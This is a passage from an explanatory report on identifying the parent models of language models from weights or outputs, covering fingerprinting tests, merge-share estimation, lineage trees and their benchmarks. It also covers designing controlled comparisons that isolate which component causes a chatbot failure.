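A statistical model turns the four signals into a probability. If a signal is unavailable, modelDNA substitutes the average value for unrelated pairs, so missing evidence does not count as a match. modelDNA names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it gives no firm verdict. If two related candidates score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

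modelDNA was tested on 15 models whose makers had documented the parents, against eight candidate parents. It ranked the correct parent first for all 13 models that counted towards the score. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.660.

This benchmark is small. If the trials were independent, zero false positives in 107 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.8%. Likewise, 13 correct answers out of 13 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 79%. The pairs reuse the same few models, so the real uncertainty is greater. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to artificial examples and advise trusting the rankings more than the exact values.

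They left the other two models out of the score because they expected the tool to abstain. One was a quantized copy in a format the tool could not fully read. The tool gave no verdict on it but still ranked the right parent first. For the other, SOLAR, the tool reported no match and noted the different number of layers. An investigator who overlooked that note could wrongly conclude that SOLAR was independent.

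### Recovering the proportions of a merge

modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods come close to taking a weighted average of the parents' weights. Suppose that at one position parent A has the value 0.52, parent B has 0.48 and the merged model has 0.506. If the shares add up to 1, A's share is (0.506 − 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.48), or 65%. Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, it can find the shares that best fit all the sampled weights together.

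Because the parents usually share a base model, their weights are almost identical, with similarities of 0.99 or more. An ordinary fit would therefore estimate each parent's share unreliably. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to 1 so they can subtract the base model's weights and fit only the changes made by fine-tuning, which usually differ much more from parent to parent.

modelDNA's estimates were checked against recipes that the merges' creators had published. For Monarch-7B, the parents' published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose creator had varied the shares from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published shares.

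Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even for an ordinary fine-tuned model, so finding plausible shares does not prove that a merge took place. modelDNA therefore reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The mixture removed 78% of that error for NeuralPipe but only 22% for Monarch, so modelDNA labelled Monarch ambiguous even though its estimated shares were nearly right.

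The result also depends on which candidate parents the investigator supplies. For AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from Monarch-7B, modelDNA assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. When the only candidates were Monarch's own parents, one of them received a share of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry and doesn't show how AlphaMonarch was made.

### Reconstructing a family tree

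Copied weights show that two models are related, but the investigator also needs to know which came first, because a flaw that first appeared in a child model does not affect its parent.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen's MoTHer method (2025) reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights. It links models whose weights are close together, then uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values they include, to infer which model in each linked pair is the parent. Merged models are a problem because they have more than one parent, and a tree allows only one.

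Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer which model is the parent and which is the child without reading the weights. Their method requires the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers, and some services provide these. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probabilities of the answers in the training data, and the model's children inherit this increase. A child should therefore differ from its parent mainly on the task it was fine-tuned on.

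For each possible parent-child pair, the method measures the change in score on every task. It takes the largest increase and subtracts the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. Suppose a developer tunes a base model on mathematics, raising its mathematics score by 0.5, then tunes the result on translation, raising its translation score by 0.8, and no other scores change.

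| Possible parent of the translation model | Changes from that parent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | Translation +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Base model | Translation +0.8, mathematics +0.5 | 0.3 |

With the translation model as the parent of the mathematics model instead, the score is −0.8. The method then selects the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees they built, each with seven or nine models. The method identified 74% of parents correctly when given examples from the actual training data, and 55.8% when given similar examples not used in training. Comparing the models' outputs identified 62.0% with the training data and 50.7% with the similar examples. Treating every model as a child of the base model identified 31.7%.

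The task was much easier with access to the weights. A method that linked the models with the most similar weights found every link in every tree. An investigator who also knows which model is the original base can tell which model in each linked pair is the parent.

Real collections are harder to trace than these trees. The researchers included every model in each family, used the same training settings throughout and made no merges. Their method also assumes that the investigator knows all the tasks used for fine-tuning. On Hugging Face, an intermediate model may be private or deleted, which can make a grandparent look like a parent.

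In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider disputes over a single link, where someone may present a close relative of a model, such as its grandparent, as its true parent. They subtract the child's weights from the supposed parent's and use the difference to build a third model. If the claimed parent is the true one, the third model's responses to test inputs should account for what changed between parent and child. They describe this as a necessary condition, so failing the test counts against the claim, but passing alone does not prove it.

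### What weight tests can miss

Besides shuffling units, someone can disguise copied weights by changing matrices in ways that cancel out. For example, attention multiplies certain pairs of matrices together, so doubling every number in one and halving every number in the other leaves the product and the model's outputs unchanged. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, show that more complicated changes of this kind can defeat direct comparisons of the weights. Their method compares properties of the products, which these changes do not affect. In modelDNA, only the spectra are designed to withstand such disguises, so a pair of models with similar spectra but very different direct samples warrants further investigation.

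No published test covers every way to disguise a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes could escape their method. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compared 29 pairs of models and left model merging, fine-tuning intended to avoid detection, and chance matches in large collections for further study.

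An accuser can also cheat, because some tests run chosen inputs through both models and compare what happens inside them. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found that an accuser could choose inputs that make unrelated models look similar under one such test, HuRef. An investigator should select the inputs independently or use a test that uses only the weights.

None of these tests can detect distillation, because training on another model's outputs doesn't copy its weights. Two chatbots can therefore appear unrelated in every test even if both learned the same flaw from a third model.

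## Finding a shared parent model when only outputs are available

Few companies let outsiders download the model behind their chatbot, so an investigator can usually only send messages and read the replies. Because fine-tuning tends to leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged, a fine-tuned model should reply more like its parent than unrelated models do. But unrelated models also resemble each other somewhat, so a test for a shared parent has to allow for that.

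### Comparing first tokens with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, estimate ordinary resemblance with control models. These do the same kind of work as the suspected parent but played no part in making the suspect, the model whose origin is in question. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the control models.
2. Draw short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model completes "To be or not to" with "be", so that prompt says nothing about ancestry.
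3. Send the same prompts to every model and record the first token of each reply.
4. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the suspected parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
5. Check whether the match rate with the suspected parent is significantly higher than the rate with every control.

With ten controls, the last step involves ten comparisons, and each could give a misleading result by chance. The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk at 5%. It sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. If any comparison fails, the test reports no link.

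Suppose the suspect matches the suspected parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 50%. The p-value is about 4 in a million. If the closest control matches on 57%, the p-value is 0.09 and the test does not detect a link. With 3,000 prompts, the same three-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.009, which is low enough to report a link.

An investigator with no particular parent in mind can test many candidates together. The test picks the model whose outputs match the suspect's most often and compares it with all the others. If the best match is a control, the test reports no parent.

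Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links they identified were real (precision), and they identified 80–90% of the real links (recall). Adding prompts improved recall but reduced precision, because even small resemblances became statistically significant, including those that didn't come from ancestry. On the more varied of two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

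Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on the varied benchmark, which included medical and coding models. Two unrelated coding models can look like parent and child if all the controls are general-purpose models.

Nikolić and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may behave alike even if neither derives from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia-1.4B on a text collection called the Pile, and separately trained Pythia-1.4B-deduped on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same first token on 79.8% of prompts. One fine-tuned copy of Pythia-1.4B matched its parent on only 77.1%,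 and the closest control matched on 64.5%. The test linked the two separately trained models, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Using passages from the Pile as prompts, instead of the unpredictable prompts that Nikolić and colleagues recommend, may have increased the agreement between the two models. An investigator who made this mistake would blame copied weights for a flaw that came from shared data.

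### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order of the parent's training examples. They named their method, palimpsestic membership inference, after the palimpsest, a parchment erased and written on again. Later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, so the model retains recent examples slightly better, and its descendants inherit this pattern.

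The investigator takes a random sample from the developer's record of training examples and scores each one by the probability the suspect model assigns to it. Some texts are easy for every model to predict, so the investigator subtracts the score that an unrelated reference model gives the same text. The investigator then calculates the rank correlation between the adjusted scores and the examples' positions in the training order.

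Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training. A model unconnected to the training run can't reflect that random order, even if its developer used the same texts in a different order. The test can therefore give an exact p-value without control models. It showed no significant link between the two Pythia models, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 depending on which model's training order was used.

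Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. The parents had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. All but six results had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Heavy fine-tuning can evidently hide a model's ancestry, but the three weakest results came from small models that had also become much worse than their parents at predicting the original training text.

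The test also exposed an error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a model that researchers often use. The model showed no trace of the documented training order, but a very strong trace of the order for the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Anyone who relied on the documentation to trace a data fault in this model would have searched the wrong dataset.

The main obstacle is that the investigator needs the parent's training data in the order it was used, and few developers publish this. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The investigator also needs many queries, because the correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1. Querying about 64 million tokens usually gives a p-value below 0.001 and would have cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The calculation uses the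 suspect model's token probabilities, which the investigator can estimate by sampling replies if a service returns only text. For one OLMo model, a single reply to each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016.

A low p-value shows that the suspect depends in some way on the parent's training run. Copied weights are the most likely explanation, but a developer who trained a new model on the same data in the same order could also get a low p-value. Training on the parent's outputs might also create a detectable dependence.

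Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text it had already generated, without sending it any prompts. One version counts phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data, and it needed more than a million tokens before the typical p-value fell below 0.05. The other version repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original parent assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.001. In experiments with very small models, this version stopped working when the suspect was fine-tuned on even 1% as many documents as the parent was trained on.

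### Newer tests

Two tests from July 2026 need no training data. One, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), compares models by their unusual mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It starts by asking the suspected parent 3,000 questions four times each, rotating the answer options. It keeps the questions on which the parent consistently and confidently picks the same wrong answer, unless an unrelated model tends to pick that answer too. The 40 best questions become the parent's fingerprint. The investigator then asks the suspected descendant these questions in all four rotations and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

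In one demonstration, a chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the two models matched the parent on 32 and 21.

The other test, from *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), asks models for things like a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. Bruckner asked ten such questions in four languages, usually 30 times each, and compared the distributions of answers. Testing 165 models cost $34.44.

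*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly older method, which collects each model's replies to 600 prompts and converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. It compresses these into one short list per model. A classifier trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known then predicts whether new pairs are related.

| Test | Access needed | Accuracy | Main weakness |
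|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | Token scores from the suspected parent, text from the suspect | Finds 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false positives | Both models must answer multiple-choice questions reliably |
| Single-token answers | One-word replies from both models | Names the right family for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance | Extensive further training can erase the family's habits |
| LLM DNA | Text from both models, plus known pairs to train the classifier | AUC of 0.992 | The evaluation used only 166 pairs |

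AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The accuracy figures come from different models and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tests. LLM DNA's result is weak evidence of how well it handles difficult cases, because Wu and colleagues used 83 documented pairs and 83 random ones, and most random pairs are probably easy to recognize as unrelated. Each evaluation also held back only a fifth of the pairs, which leaves about 17 unrelated ones, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 5%.

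Stemma's evaluation was larger, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and included several Qwen models that are similar but have separate origins. Stemma normally uses a single small model, Phi-3.5-mini, to reject common mistakes, so it may not reject mistakes that only strong models share. Using three such small models instead of one improved the results only slightly, but the benchmark had no models above 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Safronov and Martin did not test Stemma against a provider who knows where the questions come from and alters the model's answers to them.

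Single-token answers work better for checking that a service is running the model it advertises than for finding ancestors. At a single threshold, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, looked closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. The result can also depend on which company hosts the model. In ten of 34 comparisons of the same model at two hosts, the answers differed more than they did between some pairs of different models. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because the reasoning might change the answer patterns that the test relies on.

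A deployed chatbot is also harder to trace because the service wraps each message in a chat template and adds the shop's instructions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin reran the first-token test of Nikolić and colleagues with each model prompted in its usual format, so the raw pretrained models received plain text while most of their descendants received the same text inside a template. The AUC was only 0.556. When every model received plain text, it rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An investigator can't remove the template from a shop's chatbot, so 0.556 is the more realistic guide.

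Stemma works better under these changes, finding 93.5% of related pairs with 1% false positives when the researchers varied the instructions, sampling settings and documents supplied to the model. A chatbot that discusses only returns might still refuse to answer exam questions.

### Comparing tests on LeafBench

A shared benchmark gives a fairer comparison. LeafBench contains 149 models and deployment variants built on seven base models with 1.1 billion to 14 billion parameters. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare five black-box tests, including the paper's own method, ZeroPrint, with up to 200 queries per model. The comparison also included REEF, which examines a model's internal activity and so needs its weights.

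| Test | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs found with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | How replies change when a few words of the prompt change | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Replies to prompts designed to draw a set answer from the parent | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | The distribution of repeated replies | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Replies to eight specially designed queries | 0.632 | 25.3% |
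| Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting | The meaning of the replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 0.896 | 63.4% |

The best black-box test missed almost two-thirds of the related pairs. More queries help somewhat. ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778 when Shao and colleagues used 14 reworded versions of each prompt instead of four. But Zhang and colleagues report that the weight-based SELF method found 97.9% of related pairs on a set of 65 LeafBench models, so an investigator who can get the weights should use them.

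The LeafBench comparison did not include Stemma. On Stemma's own benchmark, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.617 and LLMmap 0.665, both fairly close to their LeafBench scores. Stemma had a much higher AUC of 0.967, but its developers ran that comparison themselves.

### Screening many models

An investigator who finds a flaw in a base model may want to search hundreds of deployed models for the base model's descendants. The base model and the controls need to answer the prompts only once, because the investigator can reuse their replies for every suspect model.

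Even an accurate test produces many false matches in such a search. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models descend from the base model, and the test has 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It finds 17 of the 20 descendants but also matches about 10 of the 980 unrelated models, so more than a third of its matches are wrong.

Precision depends on the share of real descendants in the collection, so this need not conflict with the 90–95% precision that Nikolić and colleagues reported. Most of the models in their benchmarks were derived from others in the same benchmark, compared with 2% here.

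A second test of the 27 matches can remove most of the errors:

| | Descendants | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 20 | 980 |
| Matched by the first test | 17 | 10 |
| Matched by both, if their errors are independent | 14 | 0.1 |

The last row assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both compare replies may make the same mistakes. If six of the ten false matches had training data similar to the base model's, a second comparison of replies could match all six again. The investigator would then have about 14 real descendants and six false matches, so three accusations in ten would still be wrong.

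The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. The training-order test is a good choice if the base model's developer will cooperate, since it correctly separated the two Pythia models that the first-token test had linked. Otherwise, the investigator can ask for the weights of the 27 models or records of how their developers made them. A false accusation could lead to a lawsuit, or to a developer retraining a model that never had the flaw. Stemma's developers advise against relying on its score alone to attribute a model.

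### The Google and Writer models

In a study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the business AI company Writer, both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. The average for pairs of models on the same leaderboard was about 60%. Neither company had publicly stated a connection.

Chance cannot explain agreement on 99.87% of shared errors. That rate means about one disagreement in every 770 shared errors, so the comparison must include at least several hundred. Two models that agreed on 90% would disagree about 77 times in 770. The match is also closer than one would expect from ordinary fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two fine-tuned copies of Pythia-1.4B with the original and found that they matched it on only 77% and 82% of first tokens, although that was a different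 task.

The same model, or two almost identical ones, most likely produced both sets of answers. One company may have licensed the other's model, or both may have used a third party's. The leaderboard's operators could also have sent both sets of questions to one model by mistake, or saved one set of answers under two names. The match does not show which model came first or whether anyone broke a licence.

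Bruckner found another unexplained match, between an open Qwen model and palmyra-x5, a later Writer model that the company markets as its own. Their single-token answers differed by 0.141, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The typical difference was 0.140 between two samples from the same model and 0.463 between different models. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The search covered more than 13,000 pairs of models, so some close matches could be coincidences. This match is also not evidence about text-unicorn, because both models differ from those in the earlier match.

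The 99.87% match between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 is reason enough to test one model for a flaw found in the other. Before claiming that they share a parent, an investigator should check the leaderboard's original records, send new questions to both models if they are still available, and ask Google and Writer how they made the models.

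## Designing comparisons that separate the possible causes

Chatbots with the same base model often share other parts too, such as tuning data, a filter or a host. To find out which part causes a failure, an investigator needs to compare systems that differ in only one part.

### Listing the components

The investigator should start with a table of systems that fail and systems that don't. Suppose the shops with the return-deadline problem and two other shops hand over their records, and lineage tests confirm which base models their systems use. Dataset X is a public collection of customer-service conversations that some developers use for fine-tuning.

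| Chatbot | Base model | Tokenizer | Dataset X | Filter | Serving software | Invents deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | A | A's | Yes | F | vLLM | Often |
| Shop 2 | A | A's | Yes | F | Ollama | Often |
| Shop 3 | A | A's | Yes | None | vLLM | Often |
| Shop 4 | B | B's | No | F | vLLM | Rarely |
| Shop 5 | B | B's | No | Unknown | vLLM | Rarely |

Filter F is an unlikely cause, because Shop 3's chatbot fails without it and Shop 4's rarely fails with it. vLLM is unlikely for the same reason. But every failing chatbot has base A, A's tokenizer and dataset X, and the other two chatbots have none of these, so we can't separate their effects using this table.

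Two possible causes are confounded when they change together, so that a comparison cannot separate their effects. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the example of a chemical process with two runs at 250 degrees and 1.0% catalyst, and two at 200 degrees and 1.5% catalyst. The difference in yield could be due to the temperature, the catalyst or both, and more runs at the same two settings would not show which. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes the problem as a consequence of testing only some of the possible combinations.

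### Writing down the predictions

Each suspected cause would produce a different pattern of results. The investigator should write down the expected patterns before collecting more results, because afterwards it is easy to make almost any pattern fit the favourite explanation.

| Suspected cause | Should fail often | Should rarely fail | Effect of replacing the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | Chatbots with A, with or without X | Chatbots with other bases, even with X | A new base removes the failure, but new tuning data does not |
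| Dataset X | Chatbots with X, whatever their base | Chatbots without X, including those with A | Tuning the base again without X removes the failure |
| A and X together | Only chatbots with both | Chatbots with one or neither | Replacing either removes the failure |
| A's tokenizer | Separately trained models with the same tokenizer, as well as A | Models with other tokenizers | Retraining A with another tokenizer removes the failure |
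| Filter or chat template | Chatbots with that filter or template | The same weights without it | Correcting it removes the failure without any training |
| No shared part | Chatbots of all kinds | No consistent group | No single replacement cures them all |

### Comparing four groups

To separate A from X, the investigator needs the two missing combinations, A without X and B with X. Other shops may already have them. If not, the investigator can fine-tune the two base models, keeping the prompts, chat template, filter and numerical precision the same in all four groups. Suppose these are the failure rates:

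| | With X | Without X | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Base B | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Effect of A instead of B | 56 points | 54 points | |

The base effect is the average of 56 and 54, or 55 points. The dataset effect is the average of 4 and 2, or 3 points. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of X depends on the base model, is the difference between the two dataset effects, 4 − 2 = 2 points. Here the base model accounts for almost all of the difference.

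*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) uses the same formulas to compare two methods of repairing programs for AI chips, each tested with two language models. One method led by 22.2 points with Qwen and by 18.5 with Kimi. The interaction, which is the difference between those leads, was −3.7 points, so the method's advantage depended little on the model.

Other failure rates would lead to other conclusions:

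| A with X | A without X | B with X | B without X | Base effect | Dataset effect | Interaction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 58% | 6% | 4% | 55 | 3 | 2 | Base A |
| 60% | 5% | 58% | 4% | 1.5 | 54.5 | 1 | Dataset X |
| 60% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 27.5 | 28.5 | 53 | A and X together |
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 4% | 27.5 | 28.5 | −53 | Either A or X alone |
| 60% | 33% | 31% | 4% | 29 | 27 | 0 | A and X each add to the rate |

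The last three rows show nearly the same average effects, but the failures they describe require different repairs. If the failure requires both A and X, replacing either one eliminates it. If either is enough to cause the failure, replacing only one has almost no effect. If each adds to the failure rate, replacing one roughly halves it.

The averages can therefore mislead when the interaction is large. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026) treats one factor's effect as larger only if the gap between the two average effects exceeds the size of the interaction. In the first row, the gap is 52 points and the interaction is 2, so the base effect is clearly larger. In the third row, the gap is 1 and the interaction is 53, so asking which factor matters more makes no sense.

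Changing one component at a time can miss such cases. *DoE for Troubleshooting and Improvement* warns that this approach doesn't work when a fault comes from several simultaneous changes. In the third row, the failure rate is 4% for B without X. Adding X raises it to 6%, and switching to A instead raises it to 5%, so both changes look harmless to an investigator who starts there. In the fourth row, someone who starts from A with X would also wrongly judge both harmless, because removing either one alone barely changes the failure rate.

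Large interactions between components may be unusual in a model's overall performance. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched five training techniques on and off in small language models and found that the gains mostly added up. But a particular fault may still appear only when two components are present together, and average performance would hardly show it. The study's largest interaction, 0.0122, means one technique changed another's benefit by about 0.024, because the paper divides the difference by two. An investigator should report the four rates themselves, so that readers can calculate the interaction with or without that division.

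### Allowing for chance in training

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, with different random seeds, produces two slightly different models. If the failure rate varies by 4 points between runs, a dataset effect of 3 points may be due to chance, but a base model effect of 55 points could not be. Testing one fine-tuned model on thousands of prompts measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much another run would differ, so each group needs several training runs.

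In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated why language models show cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual dataset and on the other's. This gave four groups, with three seeds per group. They then measured 32 biases in all the resulting models.

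Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the models' overall patterns still grouped more clearly by base model than by tuning dataset. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base scored 0.104, by dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. The base therefore mattered more, although 0.104 is still a loose grouping. When the comparison used scores for individual scenarios, the base scored 0.066 and the dataset 0.034. Both scores were statistically significant, so the tuning data had some effect too.

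Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others, and they conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and pretraining text, so the experiment points to the base model as a whole and cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

### Separating a base model from its tokenizer

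The shops' investigator has the same problem. Every chatbot built on base A also uses A's tokenizer, so the 55-point base effect could come from the model or the tokenizer. The investigator can't separate the two by simply giving A another tokenizer, because that would break the model.

A better option is to add model C, which another developer trained from scratch using A's tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note that Meta's OPT models, for example, use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and that MPT-7B-8k and the Pythia models use the tokenizer from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. For a fault in GPT-NeoX, MPT would be a better choice than Pythia, because EleutherAI also made Pythia and may have reused more than the tokenizer.

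If C fails about as often as A, the tokenizer is the most likely cause. The investigator should still check whether C and A had the same training data, and whether models similar to C but with other tokenizers avoid the failure. If C rarely fails, the tokenizer alone is not enough to cause the fault. It may still contribute, because some faults, such as those from glitch tokens, occur only when the tokenizer has a particular token that rarely appears in the training text.

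Only retraining can completely separate a tokenizer's effect from the effects of other differences between models. Altıntaş and colleagues say that comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3 cannot isolate the effect of their tokenizers, because the models also differ in data, architecture and training length. They therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and initial weights, but different tokenizers. Tokens shared between tokenizers started with the same embeddings.

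The models still differed in how much text they trained on. Each got 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers pack more text into each token. The model with the ByT5 tokenizer trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with the Gemma 2 tokenizer on about 471. Giving all the models the same text would have meant training some of them for longer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four extra models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount did not explain differences in how well the models handled typing errors and unusual formatting.

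A tokenizer combines several design choices, including its vocabulary size, the method used to build the vocabulary, and rules for splitting numbers or standardizing characters. Swapping tokenizers would not show which of these choices caused the failure, even if everything else were held fixed.

### Finding hidden differences

Two chatbots that look matched in the table may differ in parts that nobody recorded. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that quantizing or converting a model changes its numerical behaviour but not its name. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government website for comparing chatbots, reports that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without saying so. With closed models, the site's operators could not tell whether a reply came from the model alone or had been altered by other software.

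In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) measured how much serving software affects model behavior. They ran three small chat models through five serving set-ups, with randomness in the answers turned off. One comparison kept the weights and the underlying program the same but added a layer, LangChain, that handled the prompts differently. Llama's scores moved by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemma's by only 0.002.

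A fault in prompt handling can look like a fault in a base model. Suppose all four groups get the same badly written chat template, but only base A is sensitive to it. The failure rates could be exactly 62%, 58%, 6% and 4%, even though correcting the template would fix every chatbot. To rule this out, the investigator should repeat the test with each model's recommended template. Shops that hired the same contractor may also share hidden instructions, such as always to give customers a specific number of days, so the investigator should replace these too.

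Default settings also differ. Masoudian and colleagues found that when the user set no limit on answer length, vLLM stopped each answer after 16 tokens, while Ollama set no limit. A chatbot might seem reliable only because the 16-token limit cuts it off before it names a deadline.

The simplest way to test whether a filter is causing a behaviour is to run the model's weights without the filter. DeepSeek's R1 model often refused questions about Chinese politics or gave a stock answer in line with the government's position. A filter on the company's website could have explained this, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the behaviour persisted when people ran the published weights themselves, so a website filter could not be the only cause.

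Naseh and colleagues then tested related models on the same 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, gave such answers to about 13% of them. Six smaller models distilled from R1 did so on at most 0.3%, so training on R1's outputs had passed on almost none of the behaviour. V3's lower rate suggests that R1's later training strengthened the behaviour, but the researchers had kept only prompts that triggered it in R1, which guarantees R1 a rate of 100% and exaggerates the gap.

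### Why ten fine-tunes are not ten independent witnesses

If ten chatbots built on base A all invent deadlines, that may sound like ten pieces of evidence. But they inherited most of their behaviour from the same weights, so the tenth adds little to the first. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent systems would provide the same amount of information:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

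Here N is the number of systems and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Ten systems count as ten if ρ is 0, as one if ρ is 1, and as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, if ρ is 0.8. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of one Llama model bet on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The measured effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 whether there were five copies or forty. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit when a single model rated the same items repeatedly. For the model with the most closely correlated ratings,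 going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Using different model families helps, but less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The formula for this estimate works best when all pairs of models have similar correlations, but a second method that doesn't assume this gave 2.16.

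The formula measures how much the evidence repeats, whatever the reason, so a low effective number does not show that models are related. The 15 models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* count as only about 1.2 by this formula, although their errors gave no reason to suspect a common base model.

With ten fine-tuned chatbots in each group, the shops' comparison would still cover only two base models. The extra chatbots help to show how well the failure persists across different kinds of tuning, but finding out whether A is unusually bad or B unusually good requires more independently trained base models.

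### Ranking the evidence

The evidence generally becomes stronger, and more expensive, from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Evidence | What the investigator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Lists the components that failing systems share | Cannot separate components that always occur together |
| Matched comparison | Compares existing systems that differ in one known component | The systems may also differ in unrecorded ways |
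| Component replacement | Changes one component in a copy of the system and repeats the test | The new part may hide a fault that the old part did not cause |
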